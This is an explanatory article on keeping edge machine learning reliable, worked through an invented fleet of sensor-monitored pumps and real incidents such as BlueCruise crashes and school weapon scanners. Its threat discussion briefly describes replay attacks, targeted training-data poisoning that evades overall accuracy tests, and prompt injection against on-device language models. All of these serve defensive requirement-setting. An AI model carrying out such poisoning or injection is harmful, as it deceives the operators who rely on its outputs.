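# Edge AI for cyber-disturbances and data quality: keeping machine learning reliable on devices outside data centres

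## What edge AI is and what can disturb it

Edge AI is machine learning that runs on or near the device where the data arises, such as a phone, a car, a factory controller or a smart sensor. The usual alternative is to send the data to a cloud data centre and wait for an answer. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in guidance that took effect in July 2026, defines edge AI by where a system makes its decisions, so a device can rely on the cloud for updates, monitoring and backup and still count as edge AI. There is less agreement on how far the "edge" extends. *SoK*, a 2024 survey of the field's security and safety problems by Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, includes everything from wearables to small data centres on factory sites.

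A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs the model on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Inference is running the trained model on new input. Training usually needs large central computers, but inference needs far less computing power, and a small enough model can run on a battery-powered chip.

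### One reading from a pump

All the calculations that follow use the same invented example. A company owns 10,000 pumps, each with a vibration sensor, two temperature sensors and a battery-powered microcontroller, which is a complete small computer on one chip. Once a day, a small neural network on that chip decides whether the pump is failing.

Vasilache, Nitzsche and colleagues (2025), in *Spiking Neural Networks for Low-Power Vibration-Based Predictive Maintenance*, recorded the vibration of a real industrial pump. They took 16,384 readings on each of three axes at 6,664 readings a second, which takes about 2.5 seconds. Each reading is 16 bits, or two bytes, so one recording is 16,384 × 3 × 2 = 98,304 bytes. The invented pumps make one such recording a day.

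The microcontroller holds the recording in memory and reduces it to a short list of features. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (Darvishi, 2026) describes this step for motion sensors. One feature is the root-mean-square, the square root of the average squared reading, which measures how hard the pump is shaking overall. Others come from the spectrum, which gives the strength of the shaking at each frequency. The network takes these features and the two temperatures and outputs a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the pump is failing.

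A network like this fits easily on a microcontroller. Vasilache and colleagues' model has about 80,000 parameters and takes up 175 KB. The even smaller networks in *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming* (2025), designed for heart-monitoring patches, used 27 to 45 KB of memory and took about 20 to 100 milliseconds per inference.

The microcontroller then sends a 20-byte message containing the score, the temperatures, the root-mean-square value and the battery voltage. The message goes to a gateway, a small computer that serves the 50 pumps on one site, and from there to the cloud.

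| Layer | What it computes for the invented pumps | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Turn shaking and heat into numbers | 98,304 bytes of vibration and two temperatures, over a short wire |
| Microcontroller (10,000) | Features and inference | One 20-byte message a day |
| Gateway (200) | Checks which pumps have reported, compares neighbours, stores messages while the outside link is down | The site's messages, in a batch |
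| Cloud | Trains the model, keeps fleet-wide statistics, prepares updates | New model versions, back down to the pumps |

Other systems divide the work differently. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026) describes a dairy plant where the microcontroller node only collects vibration data and a small edge computer with 4 GB of memory runs the models. Both arrangements are edge AI, but a broken edge computer in the dairy stops monitoring for every machine it serves, while a broken microcontroller stops it for one pump.

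Two more terms concern how far to trust the score. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and its training data. If the company trained the network on pumps moving water and then installs it on pumps moving syrup, the vibration will look different even when nothing is wrong. Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence scores and how often it is right. Suppose the network scores 1,000 readings at 0.8. If the pump is failing in about 800 of those cases, the score is well calibrated. If it is failing in 400, the score may still rank pumps usefully, but anyone who reads it as a probability will expect twice as many failures as there are. Distribution shift can ruin calibration without visible signs, because the network still produces scores between 0 and 1.

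### The case for the edge, and its limits

For the pumps, the best argument for running inference on the device is the amount of data. If they use LoRaWAN, a long-range, low-power radio system, each message can hold at most 222 bytes at the fastest setting described in *Energy Overhead in Sensor Nodes* (Karic, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) and 51 at the slowest, and each device must transmit less than 1% of the time. The 20-byte result fits in one message. The raw recording needs 443 messages at the fast setting (5,500 bits a second) and 1,928 at the slow one (250 bits a second). Under the 1% limit, sending it would take about four hours at the fast setting and more than three and a half days at the slow one, and there is a new recording every day. On a poor radio link, daily vibration analysis is therefore possible only if inference runs on the pump.

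Processing data on the device also saves energy, though how much depends on what is counted. *Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems* (2026), a review of machine learning on microcontrollers, reports that transmission uses orders of magnitude more energy than local processing. Karic and colleagues measured the whole sensor node, including sensing, sleep and sending results, for image and audio tasks. Classifying on the device cut energy use by a factor of 1.7 to 6.9 compared with sending the raw data. This figure is much smaller, but more useful for estimating battery life because it covers the whole node.

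Speed is the benefit that advocates mention most, but it has the weakest support. In *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge*, Boadu, Kyei and colleagues (2026) compared local inference with a cloud round trip for machine-monitoring data. The local decision took 0.09 milliseconds and the round trip took 23.1. Traffic to the cloud fell from 63.6 KB to 7.2 KB per 200 readings, a cut of 89% (they print 86.8%, which does not match their figures). But their local "gateway" was a rented server in an Amazon data centre, and the sensor data were synthetic. A real factory would probably have a longer round trip and a slower local computer, so neither time applies directly there.

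Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, argue that the cloud can be the faster option even for emergency braking. Their reasoning is that a powerful remote processor may save more time on the computation than the network costs. Let *d* be the inference time on the device, *c* the inference time in the cloud and *F* the number of inputs per second. On average, the cloud answers sooner if

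network round trip < *d* / (1 − *Fd*) − *c* / (1 − *Fc*)

The denominators account for queueing, since each new input waits longer when the processor is busier. For example, if a camera produces 10 images a second, with *d* = 60 milliseconds and *c* = 10, the right-hand side is 150 − 11 = 139 milliseconds. In *EdgeFaaS* (2026), average round trips from devices to the cloud at five sites ran from 160 to 210 milliseconds, so on those links the device would respond sooner. On the links that Sharma and colleagues have in mind, with delays of a few tens of milliseconds, the cloud would respond much sooner. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) reaches a similar result for the large models that steer robots from camera images and spoken instructions. It finds that servers outperform on-device inference in most scenarios, except on very poor networks.

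However, the formula uses averages, so it is of little use for describing what happens when the link drops. By design, a local model can keep running through an outage, but this needs testing because software meant to work offline may still depend on a remote login or clock. Boadu and colleagues planned a disconnection test but had not yet run it.

The invented pumps do not need responses within milliseconds, because the network produces only one result a day. They use edge AI to send less data, save battery power, and keep working when the connection fails. Privacy is sometimes another reason to process data locally, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that doing so does not guarantee it.

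### What gets harder

Each day the pump discards 98,304 bytes of vibration data and reports 20 bytes, so if the score looks odd, an engineer at headquarters cannot go back to the data to see why. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) lists reduced central logging as a privacy consequence of patchy connections. Less logging may well be good for privacy, but it makes diagnosis harder.

Attackers may also have physical access to the hardware. A cloud server sits behind locked doors, but a pump may sit in a shed beside a field, where a stranger can open the case, swap a sensor or try to read secrets off the chip. Any protection has to share the device's small memory and battery with everything else it runs. Sen and Dasgupta point out that many microcontrollers lack the isolated hardware zones that larger processors use to guard sensitive code.

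Edge devices are also hard to maintain. A company that buys 10,000 pumps over fifteen years ends up with several generations of sensors and chips, and an update that works on one may break another. Some pumps will be offline when the update is sent. Sen and Dasgupta note that device software often goes unpatched for long periods, which leaves known security holes open. The model also goes out of date as conditions change. Wingarz and colleagues consider it much harder to keep models current across scattered devices than in a central system, particularly when different organisations are responsible for different devices.

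The shortage of labels is perhaps the least obvious difficulty. A label is the right answer attached to an example, here "failing" or "healthy". Vasilache and colleagues used a pump on a test rig with extra instruments for pressure, flow and speed. They marked a recording as cavitation, the damaging formation of vapour bubbles, when the suction pressure fell below 0.75 bar. Even then, an experienced operator corrected the labels by listening to the pump with a stethoscope. They collected about 4,000 recordings, or 170 minutes of vibration. Their model classified more than 97% of the test recordings correctly, but these came from the same rig as the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a different pump in a different building. The invented fleet has no pressure gauges and no operator with a stethoscope, and normally nobody opens a pump to check it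 when the network classifies it as healthy.

### Where "cyber-disturbances and data quality" comes from

The phrase "cyber-disturbances and data quality" comes from "Edge Intelligence for Cyber-disturbances and Data Quality", the subtitle of the National Edge AI Hub for Real Data, a British research programme led by Newcastle University. The programme is one of nine AI hubs that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funded in February 2024 with £80 million in total, according to UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*.

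A cyber-disturbance here is any fault or attack in devices, networks or software that degrades the data or the model of an edge system. Newcastle University's *Driving transformative innovations with AI research* (2024) lists the causes as system and software faults, human error, environmental noise and cyber-attacks, with attacks as the Hub's main focus. Data quality is how fit the data are for a given use. For example, a temperature reading that arrives six hours late is fine for a monthly report but useless for an alarm.

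Ranjan (2025), the Hub's director, divides the problems into data problems and learning problems in *UK's National Edge AI Hub*. The data can be missing, duplicate, noisy or poisoned. For a pump, that might mean a lost message, a message counted twice, electrical interference on the sensor wire, or false readings planted in the training set. The learning problems are data leakage (private data escaping through the model or its updates), model reconstruction (an outsider rebuilding the model, for instance from its answers to many queries) and adversarial data injection (feeding in data built to cause errors). The two groups overlap because poisoned data causes harm when a model learns from it.

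Ojha (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Theme*, sets out the Hub's three aims for data and models. Monitoring means finding out how disturbances affect the data, the learning and the application as a whole. Recovery means restoring data and models to a state fit for use on small devices. Assurance of continuity means working out how a model can keep adapting when it encounters disturbances that were absent from its training data. This is difficult because there are few labels to adapt with.

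The Hub had 12 universities at launch and now has 15. Sources disagree on its size mostly because of this growth. UKRI's launch announcement lists Newcastle and 11 others, and the University of St Andrews also gives a total of 12. A grant record at the University of Hull lists only ten, leaving out Imperial College London and Warwick. Newcastle University's *How is Edge AI increasing cyber resilience for everyone?* (November 2025) gives 15 university partners. STL Partners' *Inside the National Edge AI Hub*, based on a conversation with Ranjan in February 2026, also gives 15 and mentions York and Nottingham Trent, neither of which was on the launch list.

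### A fault, a change or an attack

Suppose the vibration reading from one pump doubles overnight. Four different causes can produce the same 20-byte message. The pump may be failing, which is what the network is there to catch. The sensor may have worked loose from its mounting, which is a fault that makes the reading wrong although the pump is fine. The site may have switched to a thicker liquid, which is a change in the world. The reading is then correct, but the network's training data included no healthy pump behaving like this. Or someone may be feeding in false values, which is an attack.

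These disturbances need different responses. A technician can tighten a loose sensor, and engineers can retrain the neural network on data from the thicker liquid. After an attack, operators need to close the way in and find out what else the intruder touched. Confusing these problems makes things worse, because retraining on readings from a loose sensor trains the neural network to treat the fault as normal, and replacing a sensor doesn't remove an intruder. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about industrial control, where the wrong correction can add to the damage.

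Unlike the other two, an attack may be designed to go unnoticed. Xue and colleagues describe the replay attack, in which the intruder records normal sensor readings and plays them back while interfering with the machine. A detector that looks for unusual readings finds none. Readings from the pumps, whether alarming or reassuring, are therefore only weak evidence of whether an attack is happening.

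Ordinary faults are still the first thing to check for. Ojha's list of data problems at Newcastle's Urban Observatory, a city-wide sensor network, includes spoofing and adversarial attacks, but much of the rest is mundane, such as ageing sensors, random spikes, failed data sources, overloaded networks and queues that build up.

The guess can go badly wrong, as it did with a water pump in Illinois. In November 2011 a state intelligence centre reported that an intruder with a Russian internet address had broken into a water utility's control system and burnt out a pump by switching the system on and off. After the story reached the press, the US government's industrial security team, ICS-CERT, interviewed staff at the site, inspected the equipment and collected logs. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) states that the team and the FBI found no evidence of an intrusion. An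 official confirmed to The Washington Times (2011) that the Russian address was genuine but belonged to a contractor who had logged in to work during a personal trip to Russia. The team was still investigating why the pump had failed when it published its findings.

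## Deciding how reliable the device must be

A testable reliability requirement needs a number and the conditions under which it applies. An example is "on pumps moving water, the monitor must flag at most 0.1% of healthy pumps a day". If the requirement is only that the monitor "must be reliable", two engineers could look at the same results and disagree about whether it had passed.

The right reliability targets depend on what the device does and the consequences of its mistakes. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security ends its guidance with an exercise for working this out, called "1 device", in which an organisation picks one real device and answers four questions. What does the device decide on its own? Which inputs influence those decisions? What happens if it fails or someone compromises it? What fallback exists if the AI stops working or can no longer be trusted?

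### One device, four questions

The invented pump monitor cannot stop a pump, and a person reads each alarm before sending a technician. But nobody checks the about 9,900 pumps a day that it classifies as healthy, so leaving a pump running without an inspection is the one decision it makes alone. A missed failure is therefore the error that people are least likely to catch.

Its obvious inputs are the vibration recording and the two temperatures. The temperature readings can be checked against each other to some extent, but no other sensor on the device measures vibration. The model file and the alarm threshold matter too. If someone raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, most alarms will stop even though every sensor is working.

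The consequences of a failure depend on the pump. On a farm, a missed failure may mean a day without irrigation. If the pump cools a chemical reactor, people could get hurt. All 10,000 pumps also run the same model, so a bad update could ruin the monitoring on all of them at once. The fallback is to send technicians round on a schedule, which is slow and expensive but does not depend on the neural network.

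The answers are more worrying for BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving mode, which the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). BlueCruise controls steering and speed using cameras, radar and map data. A mistake at highway speed can kill, and the main fallback is a driver who may have stopped paying attention.

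For AI that controls physical equipment, the Canadian Centre recommends a fallback that does not rely on the AI, such as an emergency stop or a valve that a spring returns to a safe position when the power fails. If the consequences are severe and the fallback is weak, safety mechanisms and human override come first. If the inputs are weak, the priority is to check and protect them.

The Centre also sorts systems into three risk tiers (safety-critical, business-critical and operational) but does not define the boundaries between them. A reasonable reading is that a safety-critical failure can injure someone, a business-critical one can stop production or cost a lot of money, and an operational one is a nuisance. On this reading, the same pump monitor is business-critical in most factories and safety-critical beside the reactor. The tier depends on how the monitor is used, so the company may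 need stricter requirements at some sites than at others.

The weak point also depends on the kind of AI. The Centre lists eight kinds, and these six show most of the variety:

| Kind of AI | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | An alarm when pressure passes 150 psi | Someone changes the limit to 500 psi |
| Sensor fusion, which combines uncertain readings into one estimate | A filter that estimates a vehicle's position | Small biases in the inputs shift the estimate gradually, without an obvious alarm |
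| Computer vision | A camera that looks for obstacles | A pattern in the camera's view misleads it, with no break-in |
| Neural networks for prediction or detection | The pump monitor | Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) and flaws in the software that runs the network |
| Small language models | A device that follows spoken instructions | Prompt injection, where hostile text in the input overrides the intended instructions |
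| Autonomous agents | A drone or mobile robot | Physical tampering, hostile inputs and a compromised model, with immediate physical effects |

One device can combine several kinds. The pump monitor is a neural network followed by a rule, the alarm threshold, so a company that tests only the network's scores could miss a changed threshold.

### What an attacker can reach

No device can withstand an attacker with unlimited access, so a security requirement has to state which attackers it covers, for example by specifying what they can access.

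Some attackers can change only what a device senses, for example by putting a pattern in a camera's view or shaking a pump's casing. They need no password but usually have to be near the device.

Other attackers can reach the network. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues point out in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) that many industrial devices arrive with default passwords, and that engineers designed many control networks for isolated sites, without encryption. Owners often delay security updates because installing them can mean halting production. An attacker who controls a gateway could block the messages from all 50 pumps on the site, and could also alter any that the pumps do not protect cryptographically.

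Someone who can open a pump's case may be able to copy the model or replace the software, but only one pump at a time unless the pumps share a secret key. If they do, opening one case exposes the whole fleet. A useful requirement is therefore that nobody can use the secrets from one pump to send messages as another, which is easier to test than "the device must resist tampering".

An attacker who gains access to the training process can affect every pump without visiting any of them. Wingarz and colleagues distinguish untargeted poisoning, which makes a model worse in general, from targeted poisoning, which harms it on a few chosen classes while its overall performance stays stable. A model poisoned to miss one type of bearing failure could still pass a test of overall accuracy. The company should therefore limit missed failures for each important type as well as overall.

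Attackers may also attack the fallback. Chigullapally and colleagues cite Triton, malware that targeted safety instrumented systems, the separate controllers that bring a plant to a safe state in an emergency. A fallback that shares a network and passwords with the AI may fail along with it.

### How many false alarms are too many

Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 pumps are failing on a given day. The network catches 95% of failing pumps and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. These sound like good numbers, but the daily alarms look like this:

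true alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms: 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9

Only about 9% of the alarms are true. The reason is the base rate, meaning how common failures are in the first place. Healthy pumps outnumber failing ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on healthy pumps swamps the real failures. In general, if *p* is the share of pumps that are failing, *r* the share of failing pumps that the network catches and *f* the share of healthy pumps that it wrongly flags, then

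share of alarms that are true = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Catching every failure (*r* = 100%) would raise the share of true alarms only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half the alarms to be true, false alarms must fall to 9.5 a day. This requires an *f* of 9.5 / 9,990, or about 0.1%, which is a tenth of the original rate.

Overall accuracy is a particularly bad requirement here. The network is right for about 99.0% of pumps, but a useless device that never raised an alarm would be right for 99.9%.

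Weapon scanners show the same effect. New York police tested scanners made by Evolv in the subway in 2024. Police figures reported by CBS News show 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. If every knife set off an alarm, about 9% of the alarms were true, close to the figure for the pumps. The false-alarm rate was about 4%, but weapons were more common than failing pumps. The figures don't include missed weapons, so they cannot show what share the scanners caught.

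Changing the alarm threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that an Evolv weapons scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student in a school in October 2022. After school officials raised the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. If a requirement limits only missed weapons or only false alarms, the supplier can meet it by making the other error worse.

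Waiting for two flags in a row is a simple way to reduce false alarms on the pumps, but the size of the reduction depends on how often errors repeat. Errors on successive days are probably not independent, because a pump with a loose sensor on Monday is likely to have one on Tuesday. If they were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, which is about one healthy pump a day, and the rule would still catch 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%, of failing pumps on any given pair of days. If the network instead flags half of the wrongly flagged pumps again the next day, about 50 false alarms remain. The company would have to measure how often errors repeat on real pumps before relying on the rule.

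People also need a clear procedure for handling false alarms. In Baltimore County, Maryland, software called Omnilert looks for guns in images from 9,500 school cameras. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police. On 20 October 2025 the software flagged a student holding a bag of chips. A timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) shows that safety staff had cancelled the alert by 7:06 p.m., two minutes after it went out. The principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to a school police officer at 7:17. Police arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns on the student.

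The inspector general found that anyone who zoomed in on the image on a phone could miss the cancellation text. A better detector would have made this incident less likely, but so would requiring cancellations to replace the original alert on every phone that received it.

### Two requirements that were missing on the road

In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving mode, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia at more than 70 mph without braking, killing three people in total. The NTSB attributed the crashes mainly to the drivers. One was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and the other was drunk and probably using a phone. The NTSB also found serious limits in the technology.

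Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control did not slow down for stationary vehicles. Ford chose this deliberately because it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would mistake signs and overpasses for stopped vehicles and brake for no reason. Yet hands-free mode worked at up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, only the separate emergency braking system could stop the car for a stationary vehicle, and Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of that type to respond in such conditions at night.

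The car had done well in safety tests, but at much lower speeds. For a stopped vehicle ahead, US tests of automatic braking went up to 25 mph and European ones to about 50 mph. In Philadelphia, the combined radar and camera system detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, and the car requested a warning to the driver in the last 0.2 seconds. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up and then slow the car at 1 g, as the NTSB assumed, a car at 72 mph needs about 60 metres to stop, so the system would have had to act about 1.85 seconds before impact.

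The missing requirement was a top speed based on what the system could detect. The NTSB has now recommended federal guidelines that include one. A US rule for automatic emergency braking, which will apply to most new cars from September 2029, is an example of a testable requirement. At speeds up to 62 mph, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, even a stationary one, including at night with low-beam headlights. The rule is much weaker between 62 and 90 mph, where the brakes must activate but need not slow the car by any particular amount.

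Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), seems to have lacked a requirement to detect poor visibility and warn the driver in time, though the investigation is not finished. The system relies on cameras, which glare or dust can blind. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system either did not detect that its view had deteriorated or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's analysis found that an updated detector might have made a difference in three of the nine.

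A device should recognise when its input is too poor to use, and warn someone early enough to act. In July 2026 the regulator NHTSA asked Tesla for more information about a possible defect, which its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) describes as a failure to alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". An engineer still has to specify how many seconds are sufficient at each speed.

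### A sample set of requirements

For the pumps, the time limits are in days. Suppose a failing pump shows detectable signs for ten days before breaking down. An alarm within three days leaves a week for the repair. Suppose also that the pumps save battery by listening for commands only when they send their daily message. An order to stop using the model can then take 24 hours to arrive, or 48 if a pump misses a message, so the pumps could not meet a one-hour limit.

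The test also has to include enough pumps. If the network catches all 59 failing pumps in a test, the company can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of such pumps, because a network that caught fewer would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect result (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). By the same reasoning, the company would need to test about 3,000 healthy pumps without a false alarm to be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of them cause one. These should be different pumps, since repeated recordings from one pump add less evidence. Finding 59 failing pumps for each type of failure may take years, and until then the company has to accept a less certain result.

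| What the requirement limits | Sample requirement for the invented pumps | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | The network catches at least 95% of failing pumps, for each main type of failure | Run it on recordings from 59 failing pumps of each type, with no misses |
| False alarms | It flags at most 0.1% of healthy pumps a day | Run it on recordings from 3,000 healthy pumps, with no false alarms |
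| Operating conditions | Both error limits hold for every liquid and pump speed on the approved list; elsewhere the device reports "no result" | Repeat the error tests for each condition, then try one that is not on the list |
| Detection time | An alarm reaches a technician within three days of the first detectable sign | Replay daily recordings from pumps that later failed |
| Bad input | If a sensor is disconnected or frozen, the next daily message reports "no result" instead of a score | Disconnect and freeze each sensor in turn |
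| Cancelled alarms | A cancellation replaces the alarm for everyone who received it within five minutes | Cancel a test alarm and check every recipient's phone |
| Time to a safe state | Within 48 hours of an order to stop using the model, every pump has either confirmed the switch to a simple temperature limit or gone onto the inspection list | Give the order at one site with some pumps offline |

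## Checking and repairing sensor data

One sample requirement for the pumps was that a disconnected or frozen sensor must lead to "no result". The neural network can't be relied on for this, because it turns almost any set of numbers into a score between 0 and 1. A separate, much simpler program has to check the readings first. In *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning*, Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024) argue that this matters more on edge devices than in a data centre, because limited resources and scattered data make faults more frequent, more severe and harder to detect.

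### Measuring data quality

Researchers divide data quality into dimensions, since data can be good in one respect and bad in another. *A Systematic Review of Data Quality in CPS and IoT* (Goknil, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found 41 metrics for these dimensions in 51 studies of industrial sensor systems. Four dimensions cover most of what the pump company needs.

Completeness is the easiest aspect of data quality to measure. It is the share of expected values that are present, so a pump that delivers 28 of 30 daily messages scores 93.3%.

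Accuracy is how close a recorded value is to the true value. A common metric is the share of records without an error, but computing it requires knowing the true values. To get these for the pumps, a technician would have to hold a reference thermometer against the casing during a maintenance visit.

Consistency means that readings satisfy known rules and do not contradict each other. For example, a pump that has been off for an hour should not be vibrating. The natural measure is the share of readings that satisfy such rules.

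Timeliness depends on the age of a reading, which is the present time minus the time of measurement. If each reading expires at some maximum age, one of the metrics in the review gives the share of time for which a valid reading exists:

availability = 1 − (sum of max(0, gap − maximum age)) / (length of the period)

Here, a gap is the time between two successive readings. Suppose a pump's score expires after 36 hours. If the pump misses two non-consecutive daily messages in 30 days, there are two gaps of 48 hours. The score is then out of date for 24 hours, and availability is 96.7%. If the pump misses two messages in a row, there is one gap of 72 hours and availability is 95.0%. Completeness is 93.3% in both cases, so it does not distinguish them.

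The cloud program has to calculate a score's age from when the measurement was taken, not when the message arrived. The gateways store messages while the outside link is down, so a program that used arrival time would treat a three-day-old score as new.

Goknil and colleagues found no study reporting that industrial systems commonly use these metrics. The ISO/IEC 5259 series, which two international standards bodies published in 2024 and 2025, is meant to provide a common basis. Part 1 covers terms and examples. In Part 2, ISO/IEC (2024) lists 23 characteristics of data quality, with guidance on measuring and reporting them. These include the four above and others that matter for training, such as balance and representativeness. Part 3 contains the management requirements, which the certification company SGS summarises as establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving data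 quality. Part 4 is a process framework. Part 5 is for senior management, and ISO/IEC (2025) describes it as defining the "why" and "who", not the "how". A company that follows the series will have a process and people responsible for it, but will still have to decide for itself how many missing messages are too many for a pump.

A certificate for a specific dataset could be more informative. Ojha mentions D-ACE, a framework for certifying training datasets from the National Edge AI Hub's team at Hull. The Hub plans to extend it to models trained across many devices. His slides give no criteria or results, so there is little to judge yet. For the pumps, a useful certificate would at least state which liquids and pump types the data cover, how many readings are missing or repaired, and who decided which pumps were failing.

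### What sensor faults look like

Let *x*(*t*) be the true value at time *t* and *y*(*t*) the recorded one. *Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026) gives formulas for several of these faults, and the formulas for the rest follow the same pattern.

| Fault | Formula | How it looks in a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *b* | The right shape, too high or too low throughout |
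| Drift | *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *d* × (*t* − *t*₀), from time *t*₀ | A slow departure from the true value |
| Scaling | *y*(*t*) = *a* × *x*(*t*) | Swings that are too large or too small |
| Noise | *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*), where *e* is random | A fuzzier line around the right level |
| Spike | *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *s*, for one or a few readings | A sudden jump and return |
| Frozen value | *y*(*t*) = *c* | A flat line |
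| Gap | No *y*(*t*) | Nothing |
| Wrong timestamp | *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t* − *h*) | The right shape at the wrong time |

Offsets and drift are the hardest faults to find because the readings still look normal. A temperature sensor that reads 3 °C too high will still show warm days and cool nights. *Sensor Faults* (Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, 2010) describes detecting such calibration errors as an open problem unless true values or a model of expected behaviour are available for comparison.

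One of their traces, from an accelerometer (a sensor that measures vibration), became noisier when the supply fell from 6 volts to below 5. On a pump, a weak battery could therefore look like stronger vibration, which is also a sign of a failing bearing. This is a good reason to include the battery voltage in the daily message.

### How common faults are

Sharma and colleagues searched for spikes, noise and constant values in four real deployments. At 64 weather stations over six months, they found spikes in about 0.01% of temperature readings and no noise or constant-value faults. In a laboratory in Berkeley, 20–25% of temperature readings were bad, mostly from the last few days, when the batteries ran low. On a lake, a faulty circuit board affected four of nine buoys, and the worst one reported wrong values 35% of the time.

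Missing readings were often a bigger problem. In the laboratory, only half of the expected readings reached the base station. On Great Duck Island, each of the 15 sensor nodes analysed lost more than 60% of its readings on at least 18 days.

An average fault rate would be useless for planning, since the rates differ by a factor of about 2,000 and the high ones come from a few long episodes. The deployments date from the 2000s, so the rates may not hold for newer sensors, although batteries still run down. The rates probably also understate the problem, because the researchers had no independent record of the true values. They found faults by eye and with simple detectors, so they would not have counted an offset or a slow drift as a fault.

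### The checks and their costs

The table lists the checks from least to most resource-intensive. The resource figures for the first six are estimates for the invented pumps, assuming four bytes per stored number.

| Check | Cost | What it misses | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Two stored limits, two comparisons | Any wrong value inside the limits | A genuine extreme |
| Rate of change | The previous reading and a limit | Drift and small spikes | A pump starting up |
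| Zero variance | The previous reading and a counter | A dead sensor with some electrical noise | A coarse sensor in a steady room |
| Second sensor | Another sensor, one subtraction | Faults that affect both sensors | A real difference between two places |
| Prediction residual | 16 bytes and about a dozen operations for a simple filter | Slow drift | A sudden real change |
| Principal components | Under 1 KB and 200 multiplications for 20 features | Faults that resemble normal variation | A new liquid or pump speed |
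| Learned detector (Tureis) | A 0.34 MB model and up to about 0.5 GB of working memory | Offsets, slow drift and some spikes | A change in routine |

The first three checks should run on the microcontroller because it discards the raw vibration data afterwards. Eight yes-or-no results fit in one byte, so the daily message would grow from 20 bytes to 21.

How well these rules work depends on their limits. Sharma and colleagues tested their rules by adding faults to clean chlorophyll readings from a lake, using limits that a program chose from the data. The rate-of-change rule raised no false alarms but missed many spikes of 2.5 to 3 times the true value. The noise rule, which flagged a group of readings if their standard deviation was too high, found all the stronger noise faults but missed weak ones, including every one that lasted only 100 readings.

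A vibration trace with zero variance can mean that the sensor has failed or that someone has switched the pump off. The device can distinguish the two only if it also has data on whether the pump is running.

### Two temperature sensors

Suppose the two temperature sensors on a pump sit side by side and each has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If the errors are independent, the difference between the sensors has a standard deviation of

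√(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 °C

A common choice is to raise an alarm when the difference exceeds three standard deviations, which here is about 2.1 °C. If one sensor starts to drift by 0.1 °C a day, the average difference reaches this limit after about 21 days.

That is slow, and the false alarms are a bigger problem. Normally distributed noise exceeds three standard deviations 0.27% of the time. At one comparison a minute, a healthy pump produces about four false alarms a day (1,440 × 0.0027), and the fleet produces about 39,000.

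One remedy is a persistence rule, such as waiting for two flags in a row before acting on a daily pump alarm. Another is to average the differences before comparing them with the limit. The average of *n* independent errors has a standard deviation √*n* times smaller than that of a single error, so the limit can be much tighter.

| Rule | Limit | False alarms across 10,000 healthy pumps | When it finds the drift |
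|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 2.1 °C | 39,000 a day | Day 21, when half of all comparisons exceed the limit |
| Three minutes in a row | 2.1 °C | One every three or four days | Around day 11 |
| Hourly average | 0.27 °C | 650 a day | Within 3 days |
| Daily average | 0.056 °C | 27 a day | By the second day |

The persistence rule finds the drift before day 21 because large random differences become more common as the sensors' readings move apart, and eventually three occur in a row.

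These figures are too optimistic because, as with the daily alarms, the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the sun warms one side of the pump for an hour, 60 comparisons share much the same error. If a day contains only 24 independent errors instead of 1,440, the daily average has a standard deviation of 0.14 °C, and the limit of 0.056 °C would flag a healthy pump on about 70% of days. A safer limit of 0.43 °C would detect the drift on the fifth day, still much sooner than three weeks. The company should measure how much the daily averages vary on healthy pumps and set the limit from that.

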